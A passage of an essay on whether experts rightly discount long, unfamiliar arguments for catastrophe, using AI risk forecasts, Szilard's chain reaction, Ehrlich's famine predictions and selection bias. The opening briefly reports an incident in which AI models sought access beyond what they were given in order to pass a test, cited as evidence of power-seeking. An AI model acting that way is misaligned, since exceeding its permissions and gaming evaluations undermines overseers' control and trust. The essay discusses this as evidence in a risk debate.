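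However, demonstrations of harmful power-seeking were among the sceptics' top cruxes, so they should respond to the Hugging Face incident. They might say that the models were acting only to pass a test and made no attempt to gain lasting power. Believers could answer that Carlsmith's argument predicts models seeking access as a means to some other goal. Both points are fair and suggest a modest change in the sceptics' estimates.

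Experts on the whole still think an AI-related catastrophe is unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (September 2026) reports that they estimate a 0.3% chance of one by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050.

### Szilard and Ehrlich

People often defend or attack the discount with examples from history. Its critics often cite the physicist Leo Szilard. In September 1933, *The Times* reported that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard read the report in London and soon thought of a way to do it. If some element released two neutrons for every one it absorbed, a large enough lump could sustain a chain reaction, and perhaps explode.

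Szilard didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction. The British War Office saw no reason to keep his patent secret, though the Admiralty accepted it. His experiments with likely elements failed, and in December 1938 he suggested that the Admiralty withdraw the patent. That same month, chemists in Berlin found the first evidence that uranium atoms split. Szilard later recalled that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi still put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at about 10%. Fermi and Szilard helped to build the reactor that achieved a chain reaction in 1942, and atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945.

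The usual example on the other side is *The Population Bomb* (1968) by the biologist Paul Ehrlich. It opens with the claim that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over", and Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. The famines of that decade were terrible, but they killed a small fraction of that number. New varieties of wheat and rice, with more fertiliser and irrigation, helped food production grow faster than the population.

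Neither example is a clear test of the discount. People who doubted Szilard's first candidate elements were right about them, and his conclusion came true by a route he hadn't foreseen. The outcome alone doesn't show that Fermi's 10% was a mistake. Ehrlich's argument was short, and its main idea had been familiar since Thomas Malthus wrote about population in 1798. Its failure is a reason to be careful with confident experts, but it is little evidence about long or unfamiliar arguments.

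Even perfect examples couldn't show how often such arguments are right, because people remember them for how they turned out. Suppose 1,000 people have argued that some new development would lead to disaster, and 50 were right. If writers keep retelling 20 of the successes and 20 of the failures, half of the famous warnings will have been right, compared with 5% of all the warnings. Believers and sceptics who choose examples to suit their views can get any rate from zero to 100%.

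The scoring of AI forecasts has the same problem. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026, it had settled five, and only the prediction of a gold medal at the maths olympiad had succeeded. The four failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Bold predictions with early deadlines attract attention and often fail, so this list makes AI look overhyped, while Todd's makes it look underestimated. The ledger also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd treats it as nearly right.

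### What an unbiased sample would require

To find out how often such arguments are right, a researcher would have to choose cases without regard to their outcomes. She might search certain newspapers, journals and government reports from 1900 to 1980, list every argument that a new development would cause a disaster by a given date, and draw a few hundred at random. She should do the same for arguments that a new development was safe, since the discount may apply to those too.

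People who didn't know the outcomes would then count each argument's premises and judge how strange the argument would have seemed at the time. This would be hard for famous cases, because anyone would recognise an argument about splitting atoms even without Szilard's name on it. The researcher would also need to know how likely informed people thought each conclusion was when they heard the argument, but few people in the past wrote down such estimates. If informed people gave a group of conclusions an average probability of 5%, and about 5% came true, their discount was about right, even if it looks foolish in the cases that came true.

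Some warnings also prevent what they predict. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the worst damage never came. It would be unfair to count the warning as a false alarm, so the researcher would have to judge what would have happened if everyone had ignored it.

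A historian would need many cases to measure how often such arguments turn out to be right. If five out of 100 did, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Comparing long arguments with short ones, and strange ones with familiar ones, would take several times as many cases. The sample could also include only disasters small enough to leave survivors, so readers would still have to judge how similar these are to the end of human control.

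Tournaments avoid some of these problems because the organisers choose the questions and record the probabilities before anyone knows the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's next set of questions resolves in 2030. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and specialists 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Like most tournament questions, this one is about a single claim. To test the discount for length, organisers would also need enough questions about outcomes that depend on many steps to be able to compare forecasts with results.
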